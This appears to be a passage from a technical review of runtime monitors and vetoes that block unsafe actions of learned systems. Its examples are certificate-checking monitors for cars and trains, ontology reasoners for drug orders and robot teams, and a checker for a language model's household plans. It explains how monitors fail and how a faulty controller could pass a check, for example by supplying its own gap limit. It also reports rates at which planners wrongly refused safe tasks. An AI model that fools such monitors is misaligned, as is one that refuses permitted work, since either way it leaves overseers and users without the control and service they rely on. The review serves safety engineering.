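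### Certified control

In the team's solution, certified control, the main controller does the difficult work of finding evidence that its proposed action is safe. It may use any algorithm, including a neural network. The controller puts the evidence into a *certificate*, and the monitor only checks the certificate. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku.

For a car that wants to continue ahead in snow, the design works as follows:

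1. The LiDAR unit adds a cryptographic signature to each point it measures. The controller can then choose among the points, but it can't move one or invent one.
2. The controller looks for points with unusually few neighbours, labels them as snow and leaves them out.
3. It arranges the remaining points in horizontal rows and sends them to the monitor with the proposed action, the edges of the lane and the stopping distance.
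4. The monitor checks *distance* (every point is at least the stopping distance away), *spread* (the points reach from one edge of the lane to the other, and from bottom to top) and *density* (no gap between neighbouring points or rows exceeds a limit).
5. If the certificate passes every check, the car continues. Otherwise the monitor blocks the action.

Each point is evidence that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. A controller can't create such evidence by leaving points out. If it misclassifies a motorcycle as snow and drops the motorcycle's points, the certificate has a hole and fails the density check.

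The size of the obstacles that the monitor is certain to catch follows from a short lemma. Let $x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}$ be the positions of the points in one row, from left to right across the lane, and let $\delta$ be the largest permitted gap. Suppose that

$$|x_0 - \text{left}| \le \delta, \qquad |x_{i+1} - x_i| \le \delta, \qquad |x_{n-1} - \text{right}| \le \delta$$

Then every stretch of the lane wider than $\delta$ contains at least one point, because neighbouring points are at most $\delta$ apart. If $\delta$ is 20 cm, for example, a motorcycle 70 cm wide covers at least one point in the row. If the motorcycle were closer than the stopping distance, the beam for that point would have hit it and returned a shorter distance, so the certificate would fail the distance check. The same reasoning applies vertically. A valid certificate therefore rules out any obstacle in the checked area that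 is wider than the horizontal gap and taller than the vertical one (plus an allowance for uneven rows).

### The tests and the proof

Jackson and colleagues tried the design on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a LiDAR on top. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow. When there was enough room ahead, the monitor accepted the certificate despite the confetti. The team then changed the controller so that it wrongly filtered out thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The missing points left gaps, and the monitor rejected the certificate.

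These tests show that the design can tolerate snow and catch a controller's mistake, but the team reported no error rates. The car also lacked parts of the full design. It couldn't measure its speed accurately, so the monitor always assumed top speed, and the car's software didn't sign the LiDAR points. In separate timing tests, a simple scheme based on a shared secret signed and verified 100 points in 1.4 ms, while RSA, a common public-key method, took about half a second.

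The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller had 2,162, though all but 98 of the controller's lines came from two general-purpose libraries. The controller used no machine learning, however, and a real driving system would be far larger. The team also simplified the monitor by making the controller sort the points beforehand, which removed a sorting routine from the code that had to be correct.

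The team proved by hand that the 32 lines carry out the specified checks, stating what must be true at each stage of the program. They also proved a lemma that a certificate which passes the checks rules out obstacles above the minimum size. Z3, an automatic theorem prover, confirmed the lemma for rows of up to about 100 points. The *trusted base*, the parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold, still includes the LiDAR, the brakes and the software that operates them, but no longer includes the perception system.

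The monitor relies on some inputs that it does not check. It proves that a rectangle of road is clear, but the controller sets the rectangle's position. If the controller has the lane's position wrong, the proof covers the wrong piece of road. The published code also takes the stopping distance and the permitted gaps as inputs. A real monitor would have to store those values itself, because a faulty controller could otherwise pass the density check by sending a permitted gap of 10 m.

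The team designed another certificate for the lane's position, based on camera images. Its monitor checks that the proposed lane lines are parallel, have the legal spacing and match bright edges in the image. In a Tesla dashcam image where sunlight reflecting off a concrete barrier resembled a lane marking, the team found that the lines would fail the check. But the monitor also rejected a real lane because one of its lines had faded. The team considers this certificate inherently less trustworthy than the LiDAR one, because a lane marking is a social convention and a single pixel can't establish anything about the road.

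### What a valid certificate leaves open

A LiDAR certificate contains information only about shape and size. A paper bag leaves the same hole in it as a falling rock, so the monitor blocks the car in both cases. Tall but very thin obstacles can go undetected because the guarantee requires a minimum width as well as a minimum height. Thin horizontal obstacles are an even bigger problem at a distance because the LiDAR scans at fixed vertical angles, so the gaps between its rows grow with range.

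Certified control also adds a source of false halts that a conventional monitor doesn't have. If a bug prevents the controller from assembling a good certificate, the car stops even though the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues find it reasonable to stop a car whose software has just failed, but admit this is more problematic when stopping is risky.

The design also requires a controller that can supply a certificate for its actions. An end-to-end driving network may have no intermediate result to put in one. A company could train such a network to select LiDAR points as an additional output. The monitor's guarantee would still hold because it doesn't depend on how the controller found the points.

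### Certificates on trains

Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), of Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, adapted the idea to railway signals in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*. They used a neural detector to find signals in a shunting yard. The detector sends the monitor the image and the signal's position and type. The monitor then uses classical image processing to look for two shapes of similar size, tilted at the right angle, which is 0° for the stop signal and 45° for one of the signals that allow a train to proceed.

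In a test of three sizes of detector on 28,283 generated images, each detector made between 3,545 and 5,944 false detections without the monitor and no more than three with it. The monitor also rejected many real signals, which lowered the share of signals found by five to nine percentage points (from 58% to 50% for the smallest detector). The monitor was still an unverified prototype.

Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, then found that such a monitor can make a train less safe. They simulated 500 journeys for each combination of protections. One protection was a shield with a map of the signals, which ignored detections in other places and stopped the train if it found no signal where the map showed one. With the shield alone, 82.8% of journeys were safe. With the shield and the certificate monitor together, only 63.0%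 were. (With neither, every journey was safe, but only because a false stop signal halted the train almost immediately.)

This happened because the monitor sometimes rejected a genuine stop signal. In one kind of dangerous journey, a signal first allowed the train to proceed and then changed back to stop. The shield no longer applied by then, so if the monitor rejected the new detection, the train drove through. When the team exempted stop signals from the monitor, the share of safe journeys rose back to 80.4%.

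The car's controller has to prove that the road is clear, so the car halts if the proof is missing. The train's monitor required proof that there was a reason to stop, so the train could continue when that proof was missing. A system should therefore require proof before it acts, but never before it halts.

### A monitor with its own eyes

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the monitor its own perception, an approach that Jackson's team had rejected. This perception has a limited task so that it stays verifiable. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know how far away an obstacle is and which line on the road it must not cross, but not whether the obstacle is a van or a cow.

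Their monitor uses an existing LiDAR algorithm that involves no machine learning. It goes up each column of laser points and calculates the slope from one point to the next. The slope is close to zero along flat ground and close to 90° on the back of a car, and the algorithm marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10°. The algorithm is simple enough that the team could prove how tall an obstacle must be for certain detection at each distance. From that they derived the maximum speed at which the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle. In their simulation, that speed was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) for obstacles at least 0.75 m tall.

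The team also ran the algorithm on Waymo driving recordings that contained 7,565 obstacles posing a collision risk. An automatic comparison flagged 163 as possibly missed. The team inspected these by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had found but split into pieces. The result is encouraging, but the designers judged the doubtful cases themselves and used only 16 scenes, all in clear weather.

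This partly answers the argument about the three properties. The monitor is verifiable and, in clear air, sensitive to stationary obstacles. But the proof assumes that nothing in the air reflects the laser, so it doesn't cover the snow in Jackson's example. The proof also doesn't limit false halts, which can be frequent. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, a simulated car had to pass an obstacle in the next lane. The monitor couldn't tell which lane the obstacle was in, and the car completed only one of ten journeys.

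### Letting learned evidence back in

The 2026 design improves on this by letting the monitor use lane positions from the driving network. The car still brakes fully for an obstacle in its own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane. With this design, the car completed seven of ten journeys past the same obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane and the network missed it, the car collided in every run without a monitor and in no run with either version of the monitor. All these obstacles were stationary.

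The braking rule now depends on a neural network. According to the paper, safety standards for cars and aircraft ordinarily prohibit this, so Bansal and colleagues worked out which learned inputs a monitor may use. They drew the driving system as a diagram whose arrows show how faults can spread from one function to another. The monitor must not use any function that feeds the obstacle detector it guards, because one fault there could disable both. It may use a function with no path to or from the detector, and the team puts lane detection in this group.

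Even a permitted input makes matters worse when several things fail at once. Suppose both lane detection and obstacle detection are faulty. Let $f_1$ be the probability that the lane fault alone makes the car act dangerously, $f_2$ the same for the obstacle fault in an unprotected car, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. The probability of dangerous behaviour is then

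$$f_1 \;\text{(old monitor)}, \qquad f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3 \;\text{(new monitor)}, \qquad f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2 \;\text{(no monitor)}$$

If all three are 0.5, these come to 50%, 62.5% and 75%. The team accepts the increase because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. That is reasonable for a car drifting into oncoming traffic, but less so for one that would have stayed in its lane and braked if the lane error hadn't made the obstacle appear to be in the next lane.

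A more serious objection is that two functions with no path between them may still not be independent, because they can share a source. In the experiment, a single network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data. A fault in a shared part of that network could corrupt both outputs, which the ban on inputs that feed the detector is supposed to prevent. The experiments didn't test this, since the team assumed correct lanes and working sensors. A designer using the method would do better to take the lanes from a separate network with a different sensor.

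### Rules over learned representations

Some conditions are very hard to state in terms of measurements. No range sensor can tell whether a gripper is holding a cup properly. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, write such conditions directly over a network's internal representation of an image. The network, called an encoder, converts each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. An engineer supplies reference images of, say, an object that the gripper has not grasped. The condition holds if the current embedding $z_t$ is close enough to at least one reference embedding $z_g$:

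$$\min_{g} \lVert z_t - z_g \rVert \le \epsilon$$

Logical operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" then combine these conditions into rules about sequences of events. In one example, the rule is that the object must always remain ungrasped, and the threshold $\epsilon$ is 0.409. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth exceeds the threshold, so the monitor reports a violation. The robot has in fact grasped the object in that frame.

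The distance here is between two neural network outputs and has no physical unit, so the threshold has to come from data. One of the team's methods, conformal prediction, scores each labelled demonstration and picks a threshold that covers most of the scores. With 99 demonstrations and a permitted error rate of 5%, it uses the 95th smallest score. A new demonstration will then fall within the threshold with at least 95% probability, provided it comes from the same distribution as the others. As with calibration, that assumption fails in unfamiliar situations.

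In a simple simulated navigation task, this method raised the share of relevant moments that the monitor recognised to 93%, from 83% with a threshold chosen for the best overall balance. The share of its detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor achieved an F1 score, which combines those two shares into one number with a maximum of 1, of 0.81. A small vision-language model that answered questions about the same images scored 0.39. In a simulated block-sorting task, the monitor scored only 0.59, but the learned anomaly scores used for comparison did no better.

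With this approach, an engineer can add a new concept with a few reference images instead of training a new detector, and can state rules about the order of events. But the encoder becomes part of the trusted base, and nobody can prove that scenes with similar embeddings are equally safe. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions aren't fully interpretable and that the monitor does badly when the encoder represents different situations similarly. If the robot's planner uses the same encoder, one error can affect both the planner and the monitor. Based on the results so far, the approach is better suited to raising an alarm, or to adding an extra halt on top of a veto based on measurements, than to serving as a rule that has to stand alone.

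### When the measurements themselves fall short

A veto that uses no learned input still depends on its sensors. A load cell's readings may drift as its temperature changes or its metal ages. If it reads 10 N too low, a rule that limits a gripper's force to 50 N permits 60 N. The software can't detect this error from the reading alone, so it needs a known reference, such as a check that the cell reads zero when the gripper is empty. Wrong readings from a single sensor have contributed to fatal aircraft accidents.

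Haze cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, according to Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb. A sensor that reaches 75 m in clear air would reach 7.5 m in haze, and a car with the brakes from their simulation would then be limited to about 10 m/s. The system can apply this lower limit only if it also measures visibility. Even in clear air, a laser can pass through glass or miss a thin sheet that is edge-on to the beam.

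The proofs in *Perception Simplex* and *Synergistic Simplex* cover only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. A car that avoids a stationary obstacle also avoids any stationary obstacle hidden behind it, but it could still hit a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

An outdated map can cause errors in a train's shield as easily as in a warehouse robot. If a railway company moved a signal without updating the map, the shield in the train simulation would reject a correct detection at the new location. Live data can also be out of date, so one of Jackson's prototypes added a time stamp to each signed camera image. The monitor rejected images more than 0.8 s old and stopped the car if no certificate arrived within 0.8 s. At 30 m/s, a car travels 24 m in that time, so the stopping distance has to include those 24 m.

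A signature shows which device sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the reading is correct. Al-Eryani (2026) makes the general point in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that authentic data can be false. In certified control, the controller and the monitor rely on the same LiDAR, so a fault in it affects both. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the monitor could have its own sensor, with the controller specifying only where to look.

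Al-Eryani also proved a limit that applies to every monitor. The paper is about learned software that controls mobile phone networks, where an attacker may influence some of the measurements, but the core of the argument is general. Let $y$ be all the readings available to a monitor and $m(y)$ its decision to halt or proceed. If a safe situation and an unsafe one produce the same readings, the decision must also be the same:

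$$y_{\text{safe}} = y_{\text{unsafe}} \;\Rightarrow\; m(y_{\text{safe}}) = m(y_{\text{unsafe}})$$

The monitor will either halt in the safe situation or proceed in the unsafe one. Better algorithms, more computing power and a perfect model of the system don't change this, because the readings don't contain the information needed to tell the two situations apart.

The only way to avoid both errors is to add a measurement that differs between the two situations. It only has to show which side of the safety boundary the system is on. In Al-Eryani's example network, with three measurements that an attacker couldn't influence, the monitor could tolerate six corrupted measurements instead of two.

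Without such a measurement, a designer can still choose which error to make. Al-Eryani recommends a monitor that halts the system if any situation compatible with the readings is unsafe. When a warehouse robot approaches a blind corner, its readings are the same whether or not someone is standing behind the shelf. The robot should treat the hidden space as occupied and slow down until it can stop within the part of the aisle it can see. A sensor mounted at the corner would let it go faster when the space is empty.

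## When can a rule about kinds of things overrule a model?

A distance sensor can't detect that a drug belongs to the wrong class, or that the pot in a microwave is made of metal. To block an action on such grounds, a system needs an ontology (a set of rules about kinds of things), a list of facts about the current situation, and a *reasoner*, a program that works out what follows from the rules and facts. The system vetoes a proposed action if it leads to a contradiction or belongs to a class of forbidden actions.

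### How a reasoner finds a contradiction

Many ontologies use OWL, the Web Ontology Language, an international standard. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, wrote one for a warehouse that robots share with people. It contains statements of these kinds:

- A *subclass* statement places one kind inside another. Every rover is a ground robot, and every ground robot is a controlled agent.
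- A *disjointness* statement says that two kinds have no members in common. Nothing is both a controlled agent and an uncontrolled agent, and every human is an uncontrolled agent.
- *Domain and range* statements say what a relation can connect. Whatever carries something is a controlled agent, and whatever it carries is a payload.

Suppose the warehouse data lists worker 7 as both a human and a rover. The reasoner follows the subclass statements upwards and reports a contradiction, because worker 7 would have to be both controlled and uncontrolled. It doesn't need a specific rule about humans and rovers to do this.

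Domain and range statements can surprise a designer because OWL uses them to draw conclusions. If the data records that a restricted zone carries a parcel, the reasoner concludes that the zone is a controlled agent. It then reports an error only because a zone is an object and another statement makes agents and objects disjoint. Without that statement, the reasoner would classify the zone as a controlled agent and report no error.

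*CASPER* (Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2022) uses an OWL ontology to filter a simulated kitchen robot's guesses about what a person is doing. In the ontology, only humans eat, and they can eat only things marked as eatable. If the robot guesses that someone is picking up the table and putting it in the oven, the reasoner can classify the guess as invalid, and the robot discards it.

### Amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy

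A model recommends amoxicillin for a patient's infection with 97% confidence. The patient's record lists a penicillin allergy. The ontology contains two statements:

$$\text{Amoxicillin} \sqsubseteq \text{Penicillin}$$

$$\text{ForbiddenOrder} \equiv \exists\,\text{contains.Penicillin} \;\sqcap\; \exists\,\text{for.PenicillinAllergicPatient}$$

The first says that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. The second defines a forbidden order as one that contains a penicillin and is for a patient with a penicillin allergy. The reasoner then proceeds as follows:

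1. The order contains amoxicillin, so it contains a penicillin.
2. The record lists a penicillin allergy, so the patient belongs to the class of penicillin-allergic patients.
3. The order meets both conditions, so it is a forbidden order.
4. The veto blocks it, and the fallback is to ask for a different drug.

The 97% appears nowhere in these steps. It may even be accurate, if it measures how well amoxicillin suits the infection.

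The subclass statement is essential here because records often don't name the specific drug. *Amoxicillin Direct Oral Challenge in Hospitalized Patients With High-Risk Allergic Reactions* (2026) studied 169 patients with a history of serious reactions. Of these, 89.3% reported an allergy to penicillin in general, and 33.7% named a specific one such as amoxicillin or ampicillin. A check that searched for the word "amoxicillin" would have missed at least about two thirds of the patients.

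### Unknown facts and missing facts

Now suppose the allergy section of the record is blank. OWL treats whatever the data doesn't state as unknown (the open-world assumption). The reasoner therefore can't conclude that the patient is allergic, and a veto that requires proof of a violation lets the order through.

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, instead checks data against a stated pattern, called a shape, and treats the data as complete for that check. A shape could require every patient's record to contain either an allergy or an explicit entry of "no known allergies". The blank record fails, and the system rejects the order until someone fills in the record.

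A designer using OWL can therefore block whatever the system can prove is forbidden. SHACL also lets the designer block an action because evidence of its safety is missing, as the certificate monitor did for a car with gaps in its LiDAR points.

*KAPPS* (Hoffmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses both OWL and SHACL in a design for factories that rebuild used products. OWL reasoning infers facts such as which machine can perform which operation. SHACL then checks every change to the factory's central record and rejects, for example, an update that would have two machines in different places holding the same product. OWL alone may not catch this error, because it doesn't assume that different names refer to different things. Given a rule that a product has at most one holder and data that names two, an OWL reasoner can conclude that both names refer to the same machine.

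### A correct rule and a false fact

The allergy record may be wrong, like the warehouse robot's outdated map. *Direct oral amoxicillin challenge in a tertiary care center* (Harris, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10% of hospital patients have a documented penicillin allergy and that over 90% of those records are mistaken. *An inpatient antimicrobial stewardship team driven penicillin allergy delabeling protocol* (Shankaran, Adochio and colleagues, 2025) gives matching figures for the general population, with 10% reporting the allergy and fewer than 1% having it. Some of the errors date from childhood. *Beyond delabeling* (2026) explains that many rashes blamed on an antibiotic occur during a viral infection and don't indicate a lasting allergy.

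Of 1,000 hospital patients, then, about 100 have the label and fewer than 10 of those are allergic. If all 100 needed amoxicillin, the veto would block fewer than 10 dangerous orders and more than 90 safe ones. The odds that a labelled patient is allergic are at most about 1 to 9. By the rule for halting, the block is therefore justified on average only if giving penicillin to an allergic patient is at least nine times as bad as withholding it from someone who could take it. That is easy to accept for a patient who once had anaphylaxis, which can kill, but much less clear for one with a vague report of a childhood rash. Withholding penicillin also does harm. Shankaran and colleagues link the label to more use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, more drug resistance, longer hospital stays and higher mortality.

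Weakening the rule would put the few allergic patients at risk, so it's better to correct the records. The team at Shankaran's hospital safely removed the allergy label from 71.4% of the patients it approached. In *PEN-DEL* (2026), a project with older hospital patients, staff removed 24 labels, 10 after reviewing the patient's history and 14 after a test dose of amoxicillin. Nobody reacted immediately, but one patient developed chest tightness and then an extensive rash about a week later, and staff restored the label.

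The test dose is an order for amoxicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. An absolute veto would block it, which would help preserve the false allergy records that cause the veto to halt safe orders. The rule therefore needs a written exception for supervised tests, even if clinicians can already override ordinary drug alerts. It would also help to record how the allergy was established, so that the rule could block more firmly when the allergy was confirmed by testing than when it was reported from memory.

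### The mailbox that crossed the street

An early attempt to check a learned system's output against common sense came from Leilani Gilpin at MIT. Gilpin (2018), in *Reasonableness Monitors*, proposed that each part of a machine should have to explain the behaviour of the parts it works with, and that a missing explanation is evidence of a fault. A version for scene descriptions followed in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* (Gilpin, 2019). Given the description "a mailbox crossing the street", it works like this:

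1. A parser identifies the actor (a mailbox), the action (moving) and the place (the street).
2. The monitor looks up mailboxes in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and finds that they don't move by themselves.
3. The rule for moving requires the actor to be animate or to have something propelling it.
4. The mailbox meets neither condition, so the monitor labels the description unreasonable and prints the reason.

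Gilpin adds in the slides *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving* that a mailbox can reasonably cross the street during a hurricane, because wind can propel it. The slides also show a false alarm, in which the monitor rejected "a penguin eats food." Its data described food as an animal that lives in the refrigerator, and penguins live in Antarctica, so the monitor ruled out the two being in the same place.

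The 2019 monitor judged all 24 driving cases correctly. This is weak evidence, because Gilpin wrote the cases and no real vision network supplied the descriptions. The cases were every combination of four traffic-light states, three motions and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. In a separate survey, 100 people rated the monitor's explanations at 3.94 out of 5 for how convincing they were, which doesn't measure whether they were correct.

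Using such a monitor to filter what a car perceives is also risky. The contradiction shows that either "mailbox" or "crossing" is wrong, but not which. The object may be a pedestrian whom the network has mislabelled. If the monitor discards the whole detection, as the kitchen robot discards odd guesses, the car may not brake for that person. A safer design would discard only the label, keep the measured position and speed, and treat the object as a person.

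### Checking a language model's plans

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents VIRF, a more complete system for household robots. A language model writes a plan, and a checker simulates each step on a list of facts about the room, such as what each object is made of and which appliances are on. An OWL reasoner then tests whether any resulting situation belongs to a class that the ontology defines as unsafe.

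A safe plan passes. If a necessary fact is unknown, the system asks the user. If the plan is unsafe, the language model receives an explanation derived from the reasoner's proof (for example, that the microwave is on and the pot is metal, so it may spark) and tries again. The system rejects the task if the model gives up or runs out of attempts.

To write the rules faster, the team had a language model draft them from safety documents and cite the exact sentences it relied on. A human expert then accepted, corrected or rejected each draft. This produced 92 rules in two days.

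The team tested VIRF on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks that includes inherently unsafe ones.

| Method | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Safe tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Committee of language models | 7.6% | 57.3% | 18.9% |
| Language model that has read the rules | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| Checker that rejects without explaining | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
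| Full VIRF | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

The veto alone accounts for the 0.0% rate of hazardous plans, since the checker that gave no explanations also achieved it. The explanations made the system more useful because they let the language model repair a plan instead of abandoning a task it could have done safely. Just giving the model the rules removed most of the hazards, so the formal checker's safety advantage was under one percentage point. Whether that matters depends on how serious the remaining hazards are. A model that received the diagnostic report without the full checking loop also produced no hazardous plans, completed 76.8% of tasks and wrongly refused only 14.4%. The case for the repeated loop is therefore weaker than the case for the report.

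The 0.0% also depended on having the right rules. With only the rules drafted from documents, 11.0% of plans were hazardous, hardly fewer than without a checker. With only the hand-written rules, 1.0% of plans were hazardous. Many of the document-based rules covered food hygiene and chemicals, which the benchmark doesn't test, so they may be more useful in a real kitchen. With a weaker language model as the planner, full VIRF reduced hazardous plans from 11.0% to 1.3%.

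A more serious limitation is that people had checked the facts about each room by hand. The team's own vision system was 76.3% accurate when it described 30 scenes. If each fact had that chance of being right and the errors were independent, both facts in the microwave example would be right only 58% of the time.

The team also tested VIRF with deliberate errors, such as an object labelled both plastic and metal, or a liquid of unknown type. VIRF detected every one and switched to asking questions. But these errors all either created a contradiction or left a visible gap in the information. A metal pot labelled only as plastic does neither, so the reasoner would approve putting it in the microwave.

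### Robots that inherit their rules

OntoCBF, a system by Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, uses a warehouse ontology while the robots are moving. Its reasoner determines which safety distances apply to which robots and people. A control barrier function, a filter that changes each command as little as necessary, then enforces those distances.

Suppose the warehouse buys a new kind of drone and has it carry a chemical, a combination nobody planned for. A chemical is a hazardous payload, so any robot carrying one counts as a "hazard carrier". Another rule links the robot to anyone near its payload. The reasoner combines these facts and requires the payload to stay 2.0 m from people, instead of the 0.8 m required for an ordinary parcel.

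A new robot class can inherit a safety distance from its parent class, but OntoCBF lets it reuse the parent's braking figure only if it can brake at least as hard, because a robot that brakes less hard needs more room to stop. The standard drone in the simulation brakes at 2.0 m/s² and needs 0.56 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. A heavy drone that brakes at 1.0 m/s² needs 1.13 m.

To test what happens without this precaution, the team sent a heavy drone towards a person in 91 head-on encounters. At the most aggressive filter setting, the drone came too close in 48% of them. With the drone's own braking figure, this never happened. Li, Kubelka and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *RDFdL* that OWL and SHACL can describe an oven's modes but can't calculate whether switching modes at a given temperature is safe. A system also needs the physics to do that.

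In the main experiment, eight robots shared a simulated warehouse with four people who ignored them. The experiment compared the ontology with two hand-written tables. For unlisted robots and payloads, one table used average or ordinary values, and the other used the most cautious values it contained. The results table shows the percentage of 40-second episodes in which at least one safety distance was too short, with 100 episodes per cell. Without a filter, this happened in every episode.

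| Situation | Ordinary table | Cautious table | OntoCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and payloads known in advance | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| New robots | 89% | 17% | 20% |
| New payload | 99% | 20% | 22% |
| New combinations | 100% | 28% | 40% |
| 32 robots, all known | 67% | 67% | 70% |

The ontology prevented the failures that the ordinary table had with new classes. But the cautious table did at least slightly better than OntoCBF in every situation, and much better with new combinations. However, it made only 65% as many deliveries with new robots and 91% as many with new combinations. A designer who cares only about safety might prefer the cautious table, provided its most cautious values cover every new robot.

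### Why violations remained

OntoCBF's remaining violations came from rules that could each be obeyed alone but not together. All 466 violations in the four situations the team analysed began within a second of such a conflict. For example, two robots may approach a third from opposite sides. The rule for each pair assumes that the middle robot can use all its braking power to avoid that one neighbour, but it can't accelerate away from both. The team proved that some of these states make a collision unavoidable even though every pairwise check passes.

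In the simulation, most conflicts arose when people approached a drone or a robot carrying a hazardous load. The worst intrusion was typically 10–17% of the required distance, so a robot with a 2.0 m limit might come 20–34 cm too close. Often the robot wasn't moving towards the person. A control policy trained with the filter in place lowered the share of episodes with violations to between 11% and 65%, depending on the situation. A reasoner can show that a set of rules is logically consistent, but whether the robots can obey them all depends on their positions and speeds.

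The team also tested false labels. In each of 100 episodes, a faulty transponder reported for three seconds that the worker nearest a robot was a rover as well as a human. A filter that trusted the rover label let robots come within 0.3 m of the worker and did not account for the worker speeding up. In 60 of the episodes, a violation occurred during the fault or the two seconds after it.

The reasoner detected all 100 faults because the ontology doesn't allow anything to be both a human and a rover. OntoCBF then went back to the last consistent set of facts and braked the robots until the contradiction disappeared. It couldn't keep reasoning from the faulty data, because in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

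Only four episodes still had a violation, and the robots made about 7% fewer deliveries than without a fault. The team doesn't give a cause for the violations in those four episodes. If the ordinary violations in this situation were spread evenly over time, about 3% of five-second periods would contain one, so the violations in the four episodes may have had little to do with the fault.

As with VIRF, logic could catch this fault because the transponder added a false label without removing the true one. If it had replaced "human" with "rover", the reasoner would have found no contradiction, and the worker would have had only the protection given to a robot.

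### Objections and soft rules

One objection to ontological vetoes is that their rules are always incomplete. VIRF's designers admit that without a suitable rule, their system wouldn't flag putting a cat in a microwave as unsafe. A general rule about living things in microwaves would cover both cats and hamsters, but someone still has to write it. In OntoCBF, an object with no label more specific than "entity" gets no safety distance. Its designers suggest treating every unknown object as a human, which would cause some false halts but protect against unnoticed omissions.

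The opposite problem is an ontology that rules out something real, such as the mailbox in the hurricane. A third objection is that the reasoner's labels often come from a neural network and can be wrong, as with the mislabelled bottle of bleach.

Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, respond to unreliable rules by making them soft. Breaking a soft rule makes a description of a scene less probable without ruling it out. They multiply the network's probability for each possible description $c$ by

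$$\exp\Big(-\beta \sum_j \lambda_j v_j(c)\Big)$$

and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Here $v_j(c)$ measures how badly the description breaks rule $j$, $\lambda_j$ is the weight of the rule, and $\beta$ sets the strength of all the rules together.

If the rule that red and green lights are never lit together has $\beta\lambda = 2$, a description with both lights on keeps 13.5% of its original weight. When the network assigns each light a 90% probability of being on, independently of the other, the rule lowers the probability that both are on from 81% to 37%. When it assigns each 99%, the probability falls only from 98% to 87%. A hard rule would give 0% in both cases, even if the signal was broken and both lights were on.

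Song and Hoehndorf proved that limited errors in soft rules can change the probabilities only by a limited amount. But a single wrong hard rule can give zero probability to something that actually happens, and no amount of evidence can then raise that probability. In an experiment on driving scenes, they trained networks to recognise six concepts without labels for those concepts. The networks scored only slightly higher with soft rules (0.362 out of 1) than with hard versions of the same rules (0.336). When the researchers deliberately added a soft rule that favoured a wrong interpretation, the results shifted towards it.

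These experiments concern how a network learns, and none used the rules to stop a machine. In the traffic-light example, a network that is 99% confident outweighs the soft rule, and would do so even if the network were wrong. Soft rules therefore can't replace a hard veto against confident errors, but they are a sensible way to use knowledge that is too unreliable for a hard veto.

### Which rules deserve an absolute veto

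Song and Hoehndorf keep a rule hard only when the process that generates the data guarantees it, and they soften rules that come from experts or a benchmark. Veto designers can apply the same idea to four kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Example | How it can mislead | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Amoxicillin is a penicillin | Someone has given the drug or patient the wrong label | Absolute |
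| Physical impossibility | A component can't be in two places at once | The records are from different times, or the rule omits a cause such as wind | Absolute, if the rule states its conditions |
| Legal or site rule | Ground robots must stay out of a certain zone | The rule changes, varies by place or has exceptions | Absolute where it applies, with written exceptions |
| Regularity | Mailboxes stay where they are | Something unusual happens | An alarm or a soft rule |

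A definition rarely blocks an action by itself. "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" blocks a prescription only when combined with a clinical rule, which has exceptions, and an allergy record, which is probably wrong. The designer should therefore judge the whole chain of reasoning by its least reliable step.

Legal rules need to specify where and when they apply. Gilpin notes that Massachusetts allows drivers to turn right on a red light, but that most intersections in the Boston area forbid it. An absolute veto based only on the state's law would miss most of the illegal turns there.

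When a record shows something physically impossible, the problem is usually in the data. Hoffmann and colleagues give the example that components don't teleport between non-adjacent locations. If a factory's records show one doing so, a scanner has probably missed a step in between. Rejecting the update keeps the impossible move out of the records but leaves the component listed at its old location, where it may no longer be. The system should stop any action that depends on the component's location and measure that location again.

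A rule that is only usually true can still justify caution when an unnecessary precaution would do little harm. For example, mailboxes rarely move, so a car can slow down when something it has labeled a mailbox seems to be moving. It should never use the same rule to decide that the moving object isn't there.

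## How does a veto take control from a learned system?

Even with good evidence and a correct rule, a veto can stop a machine only if it sits between the model and the motors, and the system must have a response for when the veto blocks a command. Four well-known designs handle this differently. Simplex hands control to a second controller, and shielding removes unsafe options before the model chooses. A safety filter adjusts the model's command, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety prescribes braking when a gap becomes too small.

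### Preventing an event and forcing one

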